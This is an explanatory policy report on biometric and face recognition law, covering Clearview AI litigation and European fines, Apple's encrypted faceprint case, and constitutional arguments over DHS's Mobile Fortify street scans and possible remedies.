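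Google agreed in May 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims about face data, location tracking and private browsing, according to the Texas Attorney General. Because the settlement covered all three, the figure is a poor measure of what face data alone costs a company. Google replied that the claims were old and concerned policies it had "long since changed" (Bloomberg Government, *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases*, 2025). Norton Rose Fulbright (2025), the law firm that represented Texas, announced in November that the settlement was final.

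The table compares the Texas settlements with BIPA settlements that judges considered in the Clearview case.

| Settlement | Law | Amount | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | BIPA | $650 million | Users who claimed |
| Google, 2022 | BIPA | $100 million | Users who claimed |
| TikTok, 2022 | BIPA and other privacy claims | $92 million | Users who claimed |
| Snap, 2022 | BIPA | $35 million | Users who claimed |
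| Meta, 2024 | Texas law | $1.4 billion | The state |
| Google, 2025 | Texas law, with other privacy claims | $1.375 billion | The state |

Texas got more money from Meta than Illinois users did, but the Illinois money went directly to users, roughly $400 each in the Facebook case. Anyone in Illinois whose face a company scanned can also bring a BIPA claim against it, even if the attorney general chooses not to pursue the company.

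Texas amended its biometric privacy law, effective January 2026, so that a picture on the internet no longer counts as consent unless the person in it made it public. A scraper therefore can't rely on a wedding photo that a friend posted, though it could argue that people consent when they post their own. But the amendment also exempts AI systems developed or used to investigate or prosecute people responsible for illegal activity, and Clearview could argue that this exemption covers most of its business.

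### The lawsuits against Clearview

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a written release, which a company that scrapes faces can't get from people it has never contacted. The first federal lawsuit against Clearview came in January 2020, days after the New York Times revealed what the company was doing. The ACLU sued in an Illinois state court that May, seeking an order to change Clearview's conduct.

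The ACLU's case ended in May 2022 with the settlement that closed the database to most private customers. The settlement also barred Clearview for five years from giving access to anyone in Illinois, including the state and local police whom BIPA exempts. Clearview had to stop offering free trials to individual officers without their employers' knowledge.

Meanwhile, federal judges had combined eleven other lawsuits into one case. The plaintiffs sought money for nearly everyone in the United States whose face was in the database, and brought additional claims for residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia. The Illinois claims were the strongest because they relied on BIPA. The nationwide claim rested mainly on "unjust enrichment", the principle that a company shouldn't keep profits it made unfairly at someone else's expense.

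Clearview couldn't afford to pay damages to so many people. The first settlement talks failed in 2022 because the plaintiffs wanted a large cash payment. When talks resumed the next year, both sides accepted that the plaintiffs would have to take a share of the company. They settled on a payment equal to the value of a 23% stake. Clearview's estimated value in January 2024 was $225 million, which made the stake worth $51.75 million.

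Clearview would have to make the payment if it sold shares to the public, merged or sold itself. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the plaintiffs' rights to an investor or, until 30 September 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's final approval. Lawyers would receive 39.1% of any money recovered, leaving about $31.5 million of the estimated value.

Each Illinois claimant would get ten shares of that money, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. If 100,000 people claimed from Illinois, 400,000 from the other three states and 500,000 from the rest of the country, there would be 3.5 million shares worth about $9 each. An Illinois claimant would then receive about $90, a Californian about $45 and a Texan about $9.

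A district judge approved the settlement in March 2025, over objections from class members and several state attorneys general. On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the approval because nobody had separately represented the people who would get only one share (*In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, 2026). The sum was fixed, so a larger share for Illinois left less for everyone else. Yet every plaintiff who endorsed the deal as a class representative belonged to one of the favoured state groups, and no lawyer was responsible for the nationwide group alone.

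The court accepted that the Illinois claims were probably worth more, but said it couldn't tell how much more when the people with the weakest claims had no one to bargain for them. It did not rule that the 10–5–1 split was unfair. It also noted, as a possible warning sign, that all eight original representatives had refused to agree to the settlement and that the plaintiffs' lead lawyers had replaced them with four others.

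The appeals judges accepted paying the class through a stake in Clearview, because insisting on cash carried a substantial risk of bankrupting the company and leaving the plaintiffs with little or nothing. They also accepted that the settlement placed no new limits on Clearview's searches, reasoning that BIPA couldn't support a nationwide order and that the ACLU settlement had already dealt with the strongest claims for one. But they wanted the district judge to examine Clearview's finances before approving a similar deal, because the judge had approved this one without examining the company's revenue statements or making a finding on what the 17% option was worth.

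Two class members, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, objected that the deal rewarded them for what they were suing over. Their stake would be worth more if Clearview sold more searches. They quoted a law review comment describing such settlements as "transforming victims into shareholders". The objection is serious, but it doesn't show that the class had a better option. Even a bankruptcy might not have ended the searches, because another company could have tried to buy the database.

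The case has gone back to the district court, where the parties can negotiate again with separate representation for the nationwide group.

### What one image is worth

Clearview's $225 million valuation gives a rough idea of what each scraped picture is worth to the company. It comes to 0.45 cents per image if the gallery held 50 billion images, or 0.375 cents with the 60 billion that Clearview was claiming by October 2025. The class's 23% stake would be worth about a tenth of a cent per image. These figures are upper estimates of what the pictures contribute, since the valuation also covers software, contracts and staff. They are still close to the quarter of a cent per photo that Clearview agreed to pay a data broker in 2019.

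If Clearview's value is divided evenly among its images, BIPA's minimum award of $1,000 equals the value of more than 220,000 of them. The company would owe its entire value if 225,000 people, fewer than 2% of Illinois residents, each won $1,000, or if 45,000 people each won $5,000.

The value per image reflects what Clearview can earn from a picture, while the legislature set BIPA's damages high enough to make suing worthwhile and to deter violations. But the gap between the two amounts does show a weakness in relying on damages. A company as rich as Meta can pay a large settlement and has reason to avoid another, but a start-up that cheaply collects billions of faces can incur far more liability than it could ever pay, and the excess does not deter it. Court orders and personal liability for managers may work better against such companies.

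### Encrypted faceprints in Apple's Photos app

In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois rejected Apple's version of the argument that these laws don't apply to a company that can't read the face data it stores. The case concerns the Photos app, which groups pictures of the same person, not the Face ID system for unlocking phones. The app's software finds each face, crops it from the picture and produces a "faceprint", a template of 128 numbers (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*).

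Apple syncs some of these faceprints to its own servers with end-to-end encryption, so only the user's devices can decrypt them. Apple argued that it therefore neither collected nor possessed them. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel ruled that encryption doesn't stop Apple from controlling the synced data, because being able to lock, move or delete the data is enough to count as control.

The ruling leaves open whether Apple broke the law. Both sides accept that Apple got no written consent from Illinois users and published no retention policy for this data. But a trial still has to establish whether the faceprints are scans of face geometry, whether they can identify someone, and whether Apple controls those that stay on users' devices. The judge dismissed claims based only on the cropped pictures of faces.

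If other courts follow this reasoning, a company that holds an encrypted gallery will need written releases and a deletion schedule, just as it would for an unencrypted one. That seems right for privacy, because people whose data is encrypted are protected from thieves but may still not know that a company has scanned their faces. The requirement would also give companies a legal reason to leave templates on phones, though this is less certain to work while the question about on-device data remains open.

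### European fines that Clearview hasn't accepted

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Using biometric data to identify someone also requires one of a short list of special justifications, such as explicit consent. Like BIPA, the GDPR doesn't treat an ordinary photo as biometric data until someone processes it to identify a person. But it does protect the photo as personal data, which BIPA doesn't, so a company can break the law by scraping photos even before it computes a template.

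European regulators have repeatedly found that Clearview had no such basis.

| Regulator | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million, still in court |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for defying the earlier decision | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

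Clearview AI's EU fines come to nearly €100 million, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). That is about half of what the company was worth in January 2024. The Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024) reports that the Dutch regulator also issued four orders that effectively required Clearview to stop its current operations in the EU. Ignoring the orders could bring further penalties of up to €5.1 million, according to Fortune (2024).

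European fines against Clearview are hard to collect because the company has no EU office whose assets a regulator could seize, and American courts don't generally enforce foreign governments' fines. Clearview told Tech Monitor that EU law doesn't apply to it and that the Dutch decision is "unenforceable". *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*, published by Privacy Laws & Business, reports that Clearview never formally objected to that decision and so can no longer appeal. Missing the deadline suggests that the company didn't expect to pay. The Austrian privacy group noyb says Clearview ignores European fines and bans because nobody enforces them.

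In October 2025, Noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Executives could in principle face prison, which would make travel to Europe risky for them even if the company never paid its fines. The Dutch regulator also said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable.

European law has been more effective against Clearview's customers than against the company itself. In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the national police about €250,000 for using Clearview, and the Dutch regulator has warned organisations in the Netherlands that using it would be illegal. The fine and the warning help keep Clearview out of the European market, but searches by American police still include Europeans' faces.

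### The British case

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its courts are now deciding whether that law applies to Clearview. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator, fined the company and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no power to do either. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

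A company with no British office comes under the UK GDPR if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview denies monitoring behaviour and says an order to delete data could end its business. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal took a broad view of monitoring. Under that view, automatically collecting and sorting data can count as monitoring if someone may later use it to profile a person, even if no human is watching. The rules can also cover a company whose processing relates only to monitoring by its customers.

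Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the dispute from a written argument by Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator. Clearview loses if the judges decide that it monitors people in Britain itself. If they decide that only its customers do, they must consider whether Clearview's processing relates closely enough to theirs. They must also decide whether the company escapes British law because those customers are foreign governments. Privacy International argues that only the governments themselves could claim that protection.

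The regulator has the better argument on that last point. A foreign police force may be beyond British regulation, but that doesn't mean a private company that sells to it is too. Clearview also scrapes and indexes the pictures before any police force asks for a search.

The court had still not ruled in late 2026. If the regulator wins, the lower tribunal will still have to decide whether the fine and enforcement notice were justified, and the problem of collecting the money will remain. But the judgment would also apply to other foreign companies, including some with British assets that a regulator could reach.

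### The EU ban on untargeted scraping

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. Scraping is "untargeted" when it gathers as many faces as possible, so the ban doesn't cover an investigator who collects pictures of one missing person. The ban applies even if people consented or the database helped solve crimes. Companies that violate it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

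The ban applies only to building or enlarging a database, so it may not cover a company that just keeps searching pictures it scraped years ago, though the GDPR could still apply. The AI Act also generally reaches foreign companies only when they offer a system in the EU or people use its output there. If Clearview scrapes Europeans' photos in the United States and sells the results only to American agencies, the ban probably doesn't stop it, though it is better suited to preventing a similar company in Europe.

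Texas has a much weaker rule on scraped images. Since January 2026, it has barred government bodies from using AI to identify people from scraped images without their consent, but only if gathering the images would infringe a right the person already has. A Texas agency can therefore still use such a system if it breaks no other law.

### Property or a right that nobody can sell

These laws differ in what they let people do with their own face data. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew a distinction that helps explain the choice. The law can protect something as property, which others may take only at a price the owner accepts, or make it inalienable, so that the owner can't sell it even willingly.

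The best argument for treating face data as property is that it would give people bargaining power they now lack. Clearview has built a business worth hundreds of millions of dollars on other people's faces without asking or paying them. If people owned their face data, the company would have had to ask each of them to sell it, and they could have refused. Even if the average market value is half a cent per image, an owner could demand far more or decline to sell. Models and actors already sell the use of their faces. California law recognises this commercial value, and the class action against Clearview included a claim under that law for using people's likenesses without consent.

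The best argument against treating face data as property is that nobody can sensibly price a permanent sale. Someone who sells a face template for $20 can't know who will search for them in fifteen years or what harm a match might do them, and they can't replace their face if they regret the sale. In 2000 the law professor Pamela Samuelson noted that property rules also usually let a buyer resell. That works for cars, but people who give personal data to one company for one purpose rarely mean to let it pass to anyone else. People who need money would also sell first, so a market could leave the poor much easier to identify than the rich.

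In January 2025, Brazil's national data protection authority ordered a company called Tools for Humanity to stop offering people cryptocurrency for iris scans, which it was collecting for a project to prove that internet users are human. The authority reasoned that payment could keep consent from being free, especially for people in need. It didn't ban the scans, so people could still take part without pay. Supporters of a property right in biometric data could fairly object that the order left poor people with fewer choices and no compensation.

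BIPA lets companies disclose face data with consent but not sell it. The GDPR lets people withdraw their consent at any time, so a buyer could lose the right to use the data, which makes a permanent sale difficult. Both laws let people use their faces to open an account or sign in without giving a company something it can resell.

The case against allowing sales is strongest for galleries used to identify strangers, because the seller can't foresee who will run the searches. It is weaker when an actor accepts a fee to pose for training photos that the buyer may not use to identify anyone. The contract can limit how and for how long the buyer uses the photos, and the actor knows roughly what they are selling. A flat ban on profiting from face data would stop both kinds of sale, and a full property right would allow both.

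## The civil-liberties arguments about government access

BIPA exempts state and local agencies, and states have little power to regulate federal ones. Opponents of government face searches in the United States therefore rely mostly on the Constitution and federal statutes. They make five main arguments, and a court could accept some and reject others. For example, a judge might let an officer scan a face in the street but forbid DHS to keep the picture for 15 years.

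### Whether a face scan is a search

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge must find probable cause before issuing one. If running a face through a database isn't a "search" in the legal sense, the amendment doesn't limit when police can do it or to whom.

Since 1967 the Supreme Court has said that the government conducts a search under the Fourth Amendment when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Critics conclude that looking someone up by their face is a search in this sense, because it can reveal their name, immigration status and past border crossings in seconds. People in the street expect others to see them, but they don't expect a stranger to learn these things.

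Two older rules weigh against Fourth Amendment protection for face data. The first is that the amendment doesn't protect what people show to the public. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), a case about voice recordings, the Court remarked that nobody can reasonably expect that "his face will be a mystery to the world". Ten years later it let police follow a car with a radio beeper, because a car on a public road is in plain view. The second rule, the third-party doctrine, is that people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to others. The Court applied it in 1976 to a customer's deposit slips held by his bank, and in 1979 to the numbers a telephone subscriber dialled.

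In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court limited both rules. Police investigating a series of robberies had, without a warrant, made a phone company hand over seven days of records showing roughly where a suspect's phone had been. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed nearly all of the man's movements, that police could look up anyone's past in the same way, and that people who carry a phone can hardly avoid creating such records.

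In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police had video but no suspect. They got a warrant requiring Google to supply data on every phone within 150 metres around the time of the crime. Google first supplied the data without names, then identified three users, including Okello Chatrie, after police narrowed the list. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and that users had chosen to turn the tracking on. The Court rejected both arguments, holding that the Fourth Amendment applies however little data the police obtain, and that people don't truly share their movements with a company just by using ordinary phone services.

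The vote was 6–3, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), although Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the result by treating the records as Chatrie's own property. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie will probably lose even if the warrant was invalid, because judges can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant.

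Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. According to NC Criminal Law, it casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information in general, while Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it narrow and incremental. The Court mentioned photographs among the private materials that people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. That should help someone who keeps pictures in a private cloud account. It helps less with a selfie sent to ID.me or Persona, because the user sends it for the company to examine, and even less with a photo on a public web page.

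For face scans, the most useful part of *Chatrie* is the Court's refusal to set a minimum amount of information for Fourth Amendment protection. The government can no longer argue that a scan falls outside the amendment because it may return only a name. But the Court distinguished the old beeper case partly because phones follow people into homes and doctors' offices. An officer using Mobile Fortify photographs a face already in public view. And when the gallery consists of passport and visa photos, the government already has them. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *Boroian v. Mueller* that comparing a lawfully collected DNA profile with others in a database wasn't a new search, and DHS could make the same argument about comparing faces.

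The argument is therefore strongest when police run one person's face through months of street-camera recordings to reconstruct where they went. This would produce much the same record as Carpenter's phone did. The argument is weaker when police identify one person once, and the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on either practice. Even if the Court called every face scan a search, officers wouldn't always need a warrant. The Court repeated in *Chatrie* that police may search without one in an emergency, and border officers have long had wider powers over travellers.

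### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

Police now usually need a warrant to make a company hand over someone's location history. If they can buy similar data from a broker, the warrant requirement does not protect people whose data is for sale. Critics conclude that agencies should need the same approval to buy data as to demand it.

In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it didn't read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercially available data. On this reasoning, the Constitution limits what officials can force a company to hand over, but an agency may buy what a company willingly sells to anyone. Just Security points out that *Chatrie* leaves the question open and that such purchases may fall outside the Fourth Amendment.

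The phrase "what anyone can buy" describes phone locations, which advertisers can buy, better than it describes face data. Only government agencies and their contractors can now buy searches of Clearview's gallery of scraped photos. Those photos may be public, but the index Clearview sells access to isn't. BI2 sells its iris records to law enforcement.

The Supreme Court has never required a warrant for a face search, which weakens the critics' argument that the government avoids the warrant rule by buying data. Until the Court does require one, limits on buying have to come from legislators.

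Their best-known attempt in Congress is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. It would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from paying for data that came from people's accounts or devices, or that somebody obtained by deception or by breaking a website's terms. The last category would probably have covered much of Clearview's gallery, since many social networks forbid scraping. The bill probably wouldn't have affected BI2, because jails supply their booking records openly. The House of Representatives passed it by 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

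Montana passed its own law in 2025, the first in any state to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. It covers several kinds of sensitive data, including biometric data, but binds only state and local officials. Federal agencies have internal rules for purchases but have not always followed them. In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had used purchased phone-location data without first completing the required privacy assessments.

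### Using a photo for a new purpose

Someone who gives an agency a photo agrees, at most, to the use the agency has described. Identifying that person in the street years later is a different use, so the agency should need a new justification for it rather than relying on already having the photo.

The US Privacy Act of 1974 follows this principle but leaves large gaps. A federal agency generally can't disclose someone's record without their written consent. But it may do so for a "routine use", meaning one it has publicly announced and that is compatible with its purpose in collecting the record. It may also share records with its own staff if they need them for their work. DHS can treat itself as a single agency under this rule, so CBP can share a photo with an ICE officer who needs it. The act mostly protects US citizens and permanent residents, so it does little for foreign visitors,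 whose airport photos CBP keeps longest.

European law puts more of the burden on the organisation that wants to reuse the data. Under the GDPR, an organisation must specify its purposes when it collects personal data and may not use the data in ways incompatible with them. A separate EU directive allows the police to use data collected for another purpose only if a law permits it and the use is necessary and proportionate. They may process biometric data to identify someone only when strictly necessary.

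Even so, European governments reuse biometric data. The EU created Eurodac, a fingerprint database of asylum seekers, to work out which country should handle each person's claim. Since 2015, police have been able to search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes, on conditions that include trying their national databases first. Purpose limitation didn't prevent this change, but it required legislators to pass a law setting out the conditions.

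Eurodac also suggests the best answer to the argument. A government can't ask millions of people for fresh consent for each sensible new use, and a person living under a stolen identity would refuse. If an elected legislature debates the new use and limits it, the public has had a say, even though no individual can veto it.

There was no such debate over Mobile Fortify. In their lawsuit against DHS, the State of Illinois and City of Chicago (2026) argue that Congress has let the department collect biometrics only in narrow circumstances. They list visa applications, entry to and exit from the country and, away from the border, cases in which deportation proceedings have already begun. If they are right, the app lacks the authorization from Congress that could best justify reusing the photos. DHS relies on immigration statutes that it reads more broadly.

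### Whether identification discourages protest

In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members could expect reprisals and others might be afraid to join. Face recognition can turn a picture of a crowd into something close to a membership list. Critics argue that if people stay at home for fear of being identified, the government is restricting speech and assembly even if it never arrests anyone.

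Two Maine residents, Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan, took a version of this argument to federal court in February 2026. They had been observing and filming immigration officers, and they allege that agents recorded observers' faces and number plates to frighten them into stopping. In Fagan's video, an agent tells her that officers have a "nice little database" and that she is now considered a domestic terrorist. The two women seek to represent other observers as well. The appeals court that covers Maine has recognised a First Amendment right to film police in public since 2011.

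DHS has denied that it keeps a database of domestic terrorists. Even if that is true, an observer's picture could be in an ordinary enforcement file, because ICE keeps biometric records even of people its officers don't arrest. The Privacy Act bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person allows it, or the record falls within an authorised law enforcement activity. Much may depend on how broadly a judge reads the law enforcement exception.

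Fear alone is usually not enough to win such a case. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the US Army's surveillance of civilian political activity because the plaintiffs said only that its existence discouraged them. Hilton and Fagan have a stronger case because they describe threats that agents made to them in person. The Illinois complaint makes the more general claim that fear of questioning, photography and federal databases has kept residents away from schools, doctors and courts as well as protests, according to Biometric Update.

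Researchers have tried to measure the chilling effects of surveillance, but few have studied face recognition directly. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by almost 30% after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US government. This is better evidence than an opinion poll because it measures what people did, but it concerns reading at home rather than protesting in public. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police were using live face recognition, though some of them would presumably go anyway.

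*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether face recognition suppresses protest. They compared Chinese local governments' purchases of face recognition with records of unrest. Good weather usually brings more people out to protest, but this effect was weaker in places that had bought more of the technology. This is fairly strong evidence that face recognition can suppress protest. It can't show how large the effect would be in the United States, where protesters face much less danger than in China if police identify them.

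In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated a man's rights to privacy and free expression. Police had used face recognition to find and arrest him after he rode the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist.

Supporters of police access can reply that some people commit crimes in crowds. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the FBI used face recognition software on a picture of a man suspected of injuring a police officer and found him on his girlfriend's Instagram page. This is a good reason to let investigators search for a person filmed committing a violent crime, but it doesn't justify searching for everyone else in the picture.

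### Whether officers need a reason to scan someone

The ACLU compares a face scan in the street with taking someone's fingerprints. Both turn part of the body into data that can identify the person for many years. Police can't fingerprint anyone they like. The Supreme Court ruled in 1969 and 1985 that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by taking suspects to a station for fingerprinting without probable cause. In the later case, *Hayes v. Florida*, it suggested that officers might take prints quickly on the spot if they had reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to a crime, and if the prints would help show whether the suspect was involved. By the same reasoning, an officer should need at least reasonable suspicion to scan a face.

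DHS sets no such requirement. Under its privacy analysis, quoted in the Illinois complaint, officers may use Mobile Fortify when they "encounter an individual or associates of that individual". DHS says officers don't know a person's citizenship at the start of an encounter and use the app to identify them. It also denies that the app violates the Fourth Amendment. Its strongest legal point is again that a face is in public view. If an officer needs no suspicion to look at or photograph someone, it isn't obvious why comparing the photo with government records should require any.

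The fingerprint comparison is inexact in one respect. The Court's two rulings were largely about the detention needed to take someone's prints, while a camera can capture a face from across the street without detaining anyone. But the comparison is exact when Mobile Fortify is used to capture fingerprints, which it also does.

DHS's answer is much weaker once officers stop someone. In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), the Court held that police can't detain a person and demand to know who they are without reasonable suspicion. Making someone stand still for a face scan serves the same purpose. According to the Illinois complaint, agents in Chicago handcuffed Jesus Gutierrez, a US citizen on his way home from the gym without identification, and put him in their car before scanning his face. In Aurora, an agent was told that a 16-year-old cyclist had only a school ID, which he wasn't carrying, and asked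 a colleague, "Can you do facial?" Agents pulled over another man on his way to work and told him to take off his hat for the photo. If these allegations are accurate, agents stopped all three people rather than just photographing them as they passed by.

Gutierrez's case also shows why officers like the app, since the scan confirmed his citizenship. But by then he had told them he was a citizen and they had handcuffed him. The scan may have shortened his detention, but the detention still needed a separate justification.

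How much a reasonable-suspicion requirement would protect people depends on how courts define reasonable suspicion. In September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended an order that had barred immigration officers around Los Angeles from stopping people based solely on factors such as apparent ethnicity, language and type of work.

### Illinois and Chicago v. DHS

Illinois and Chicago sued on 12 January 2026 over Operation Midway Blitz, an immigration campaign that had begun in the Chicago area the previous September. They challenged many parts of it, including arrests without warrants and the use of tear gas, and asked the court to stop biometric scanning, among other policies.

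They argued that DHS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it and that the scanning policy was arbitrary. They said DHS had moved the airport service to the street without explaining why its earlier safeguards, such as the opt-out for citizens, no longer mattered. US law lets a court strike down an agency's change of policy if the agency doesn't give good reasons for it.

The plaintiffs also relied on the Illinois constitution, which explicitly protects people against "invasions of privacy". The state's supreme court ruled in 1992 that a grand jury must show some individual suspicion before it demands a witness's fingerprints. This is a higher standard than DHS applies with its app, but a state constitution generally can't bind federal officers. The plaintiffs tried to get around this by arguing that the scans interfere with Illinois's own ability to protect its residents.

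On 16 March the government asked Judge Sara Ellis to dismiss the case. It had said it would argue that the court lacked jurisdiction and that the complaint stated no valid legal claim, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. Ellis heard the parties on 2 September and planned to rule on 17 November.

Judge Ellis dismissed the lawsuit on 30 November. Miller (2026), in *Isabel's afternoon roundup*, quotes a Chicago Sun-Times report that Illinois and Chicago had failed to show standing, the right to bring the case. Many agents had left Illinois before the plaintiffs sued, so Ellis saw only "speculation as to possible future alleged misconduct". She added that she "does not condone" what the administration had done. The Chicago Focal's *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026)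 reports that she also cited the federal appeals court above her, which had thrown out her earlier order restricting the agents' use of force.

The ruling leaves open whether the scans are legal, because a court that finds no standing can't decide whether the defendant broke the law. Illinois and Chicago have until 1 February 2027 to try again. Ellis advised them to focus on policies that DHS is actively enforcing when they file and in which they have a direct interest.

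The biometric claim may be easier to revive than the claim about tear gas, because DHS still has the pictures. A resident whose picture will stay in a federal database for 15 years has a continuing complaint even if no agent returns to Chicago. But that complaint belongs more naturally to the resident than to the state, so someone like Gutierrez might be a better plaintiff.

### What government access has achieved

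Police departments can point to many individual successes. When the man who killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland in 2018 wouldn't identify himself, police found his name by searching the state's collection of licence photos and mugshots. The New York Police Department says its face recognition unit handled 9,850 requests in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, including 68 in murder cases and 66 in rape cases. But a possible match doesn't always solve a crime, and the department didn't say how many of these cases it would have solved without face recognition.

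In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues studied 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. They found that cities whose police adopted face recognition had lower rates of serious violence afterwards, particularly murder. They found no sign that it widened racial gaps in arrests. This is better evidence than a list of cases, but cities that buy face recognition may also be improving their policing in other ways.

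The evidence on missing people is less reliable. In April 2018, police in Delhi reported that a trial of face recognition had identified nearly 3,000 missing children in four days by comparing their photos with those of about 45,000 children in care homes. That August, the same force told a court that the system was 2% accurate. The software may well have reunited some families, but the figure of nearly 3,000 clearly can't be used as a count of them.

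Face recognition has also helped to clear an innocent man. Prosecutors in Florida charged Andrew Conlyn with vehicular homicide after a 2017 crash that killed his friend. Conlyn said that he had been the passenger. A police body camera had filmed the stranger who pulled him from the car, but nobody had taken the man's name. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that Conlyn's lawyer got access to Clearview and found the witness, who confirmed Conlyn's account. Prosecutors then dropped the charges. The search helped Conlyn because his lawyer could run it, and a system that only police and prosecutors can search would do much less for people like him.

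CBP credited face comparison at the border with catching more than 2,000 impostors among over 500 million travellers by 2024, or roughly one in 250,000, though the checks may also deter some impostors from trying. Licence agencies have found fraud more often. New York's governor announced in 2017 that face recognition had uncovered 21,000 possible cases of identity fraud in the state's licence records since 2010 and led to more than 4,000 arrests.

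Investigators of a murder or a child's disappearance usually start with a picture of a particular person and could explain to a judge why they want the name. A warrant rule is harder to apply to fraud checks, because the agency searches everyone's photo to find the few people who hold two licences. The street app resembles the fraud check more than the murder investigation, because officers often use it to find out whether they have any reason to be interested in someone.

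### Comparing the remedies

Legislators have proposed several ways to limit government searches. The table gives a recent example of each.

| Remedy | What it does well | What it misses | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Stops misuse without relying on officers' restraint | Also stops useful searches | ICE Out of Our Faces Act, a 2026 bill covering ICE and CBP |
| Warrant | Makes officers justify a search to an outsider first | Too slow for most street encounters | Montana's 2025 law on buying data |
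| Serious-crime limit | Rules out searches over petty offences | Officials can lengthen the list of crimes | EU AI Act's rules on live police face recognition, in force since February 2025 |
| Audit log | Helps to expose secret or personal searches | Works only if somebody checks it | Brazil's 2026 rules for Datavalid, which exclude police access |
| Deletion | Prevents later reuse and limits leaks | Does nothing about the scan itself | Representative Bennie Thompson's 2026 bill on Mobile Fortify |

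Thompson's bill would confine the app to ports of entry and make DHS delete citizens' pictures within 12 hours, much as CBP says it does at airports. Both this bill and the ICE Out of Our Faces Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

Some laws combine several remedies. A 2021 Maine law lets police request a face search only to identify someone who is dead, missing or in danger, or when they have probable cause to believe that an unidentified person in a picture committed a serious crime. Officers can show probable cause without knowing the person's name, which answers the common objection that they can't justify a search before they have a suspect. The EU's rules on live face recognition combine a list of serious crimes with a requirement for prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, except in urgent cases.

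Street scans would need a different rule, because an officer can't hold someone on the pavement for hours while a judge reads an application. Requiring reasonable suspicion before a scan and prompt deletion after one that leads nowhere would answer most of the objections. A log would help show whether officers followed the rule, if someone outside the agency could read it.

States can't impose such a rule on ICE, but they control their own records. In November 2025, Democratic members of Congress wrote to governors that their states were letting ICE look up drivers' records through Nlets, the police data network. A few states, including Illinois and Minnesota, had already cut off that access.
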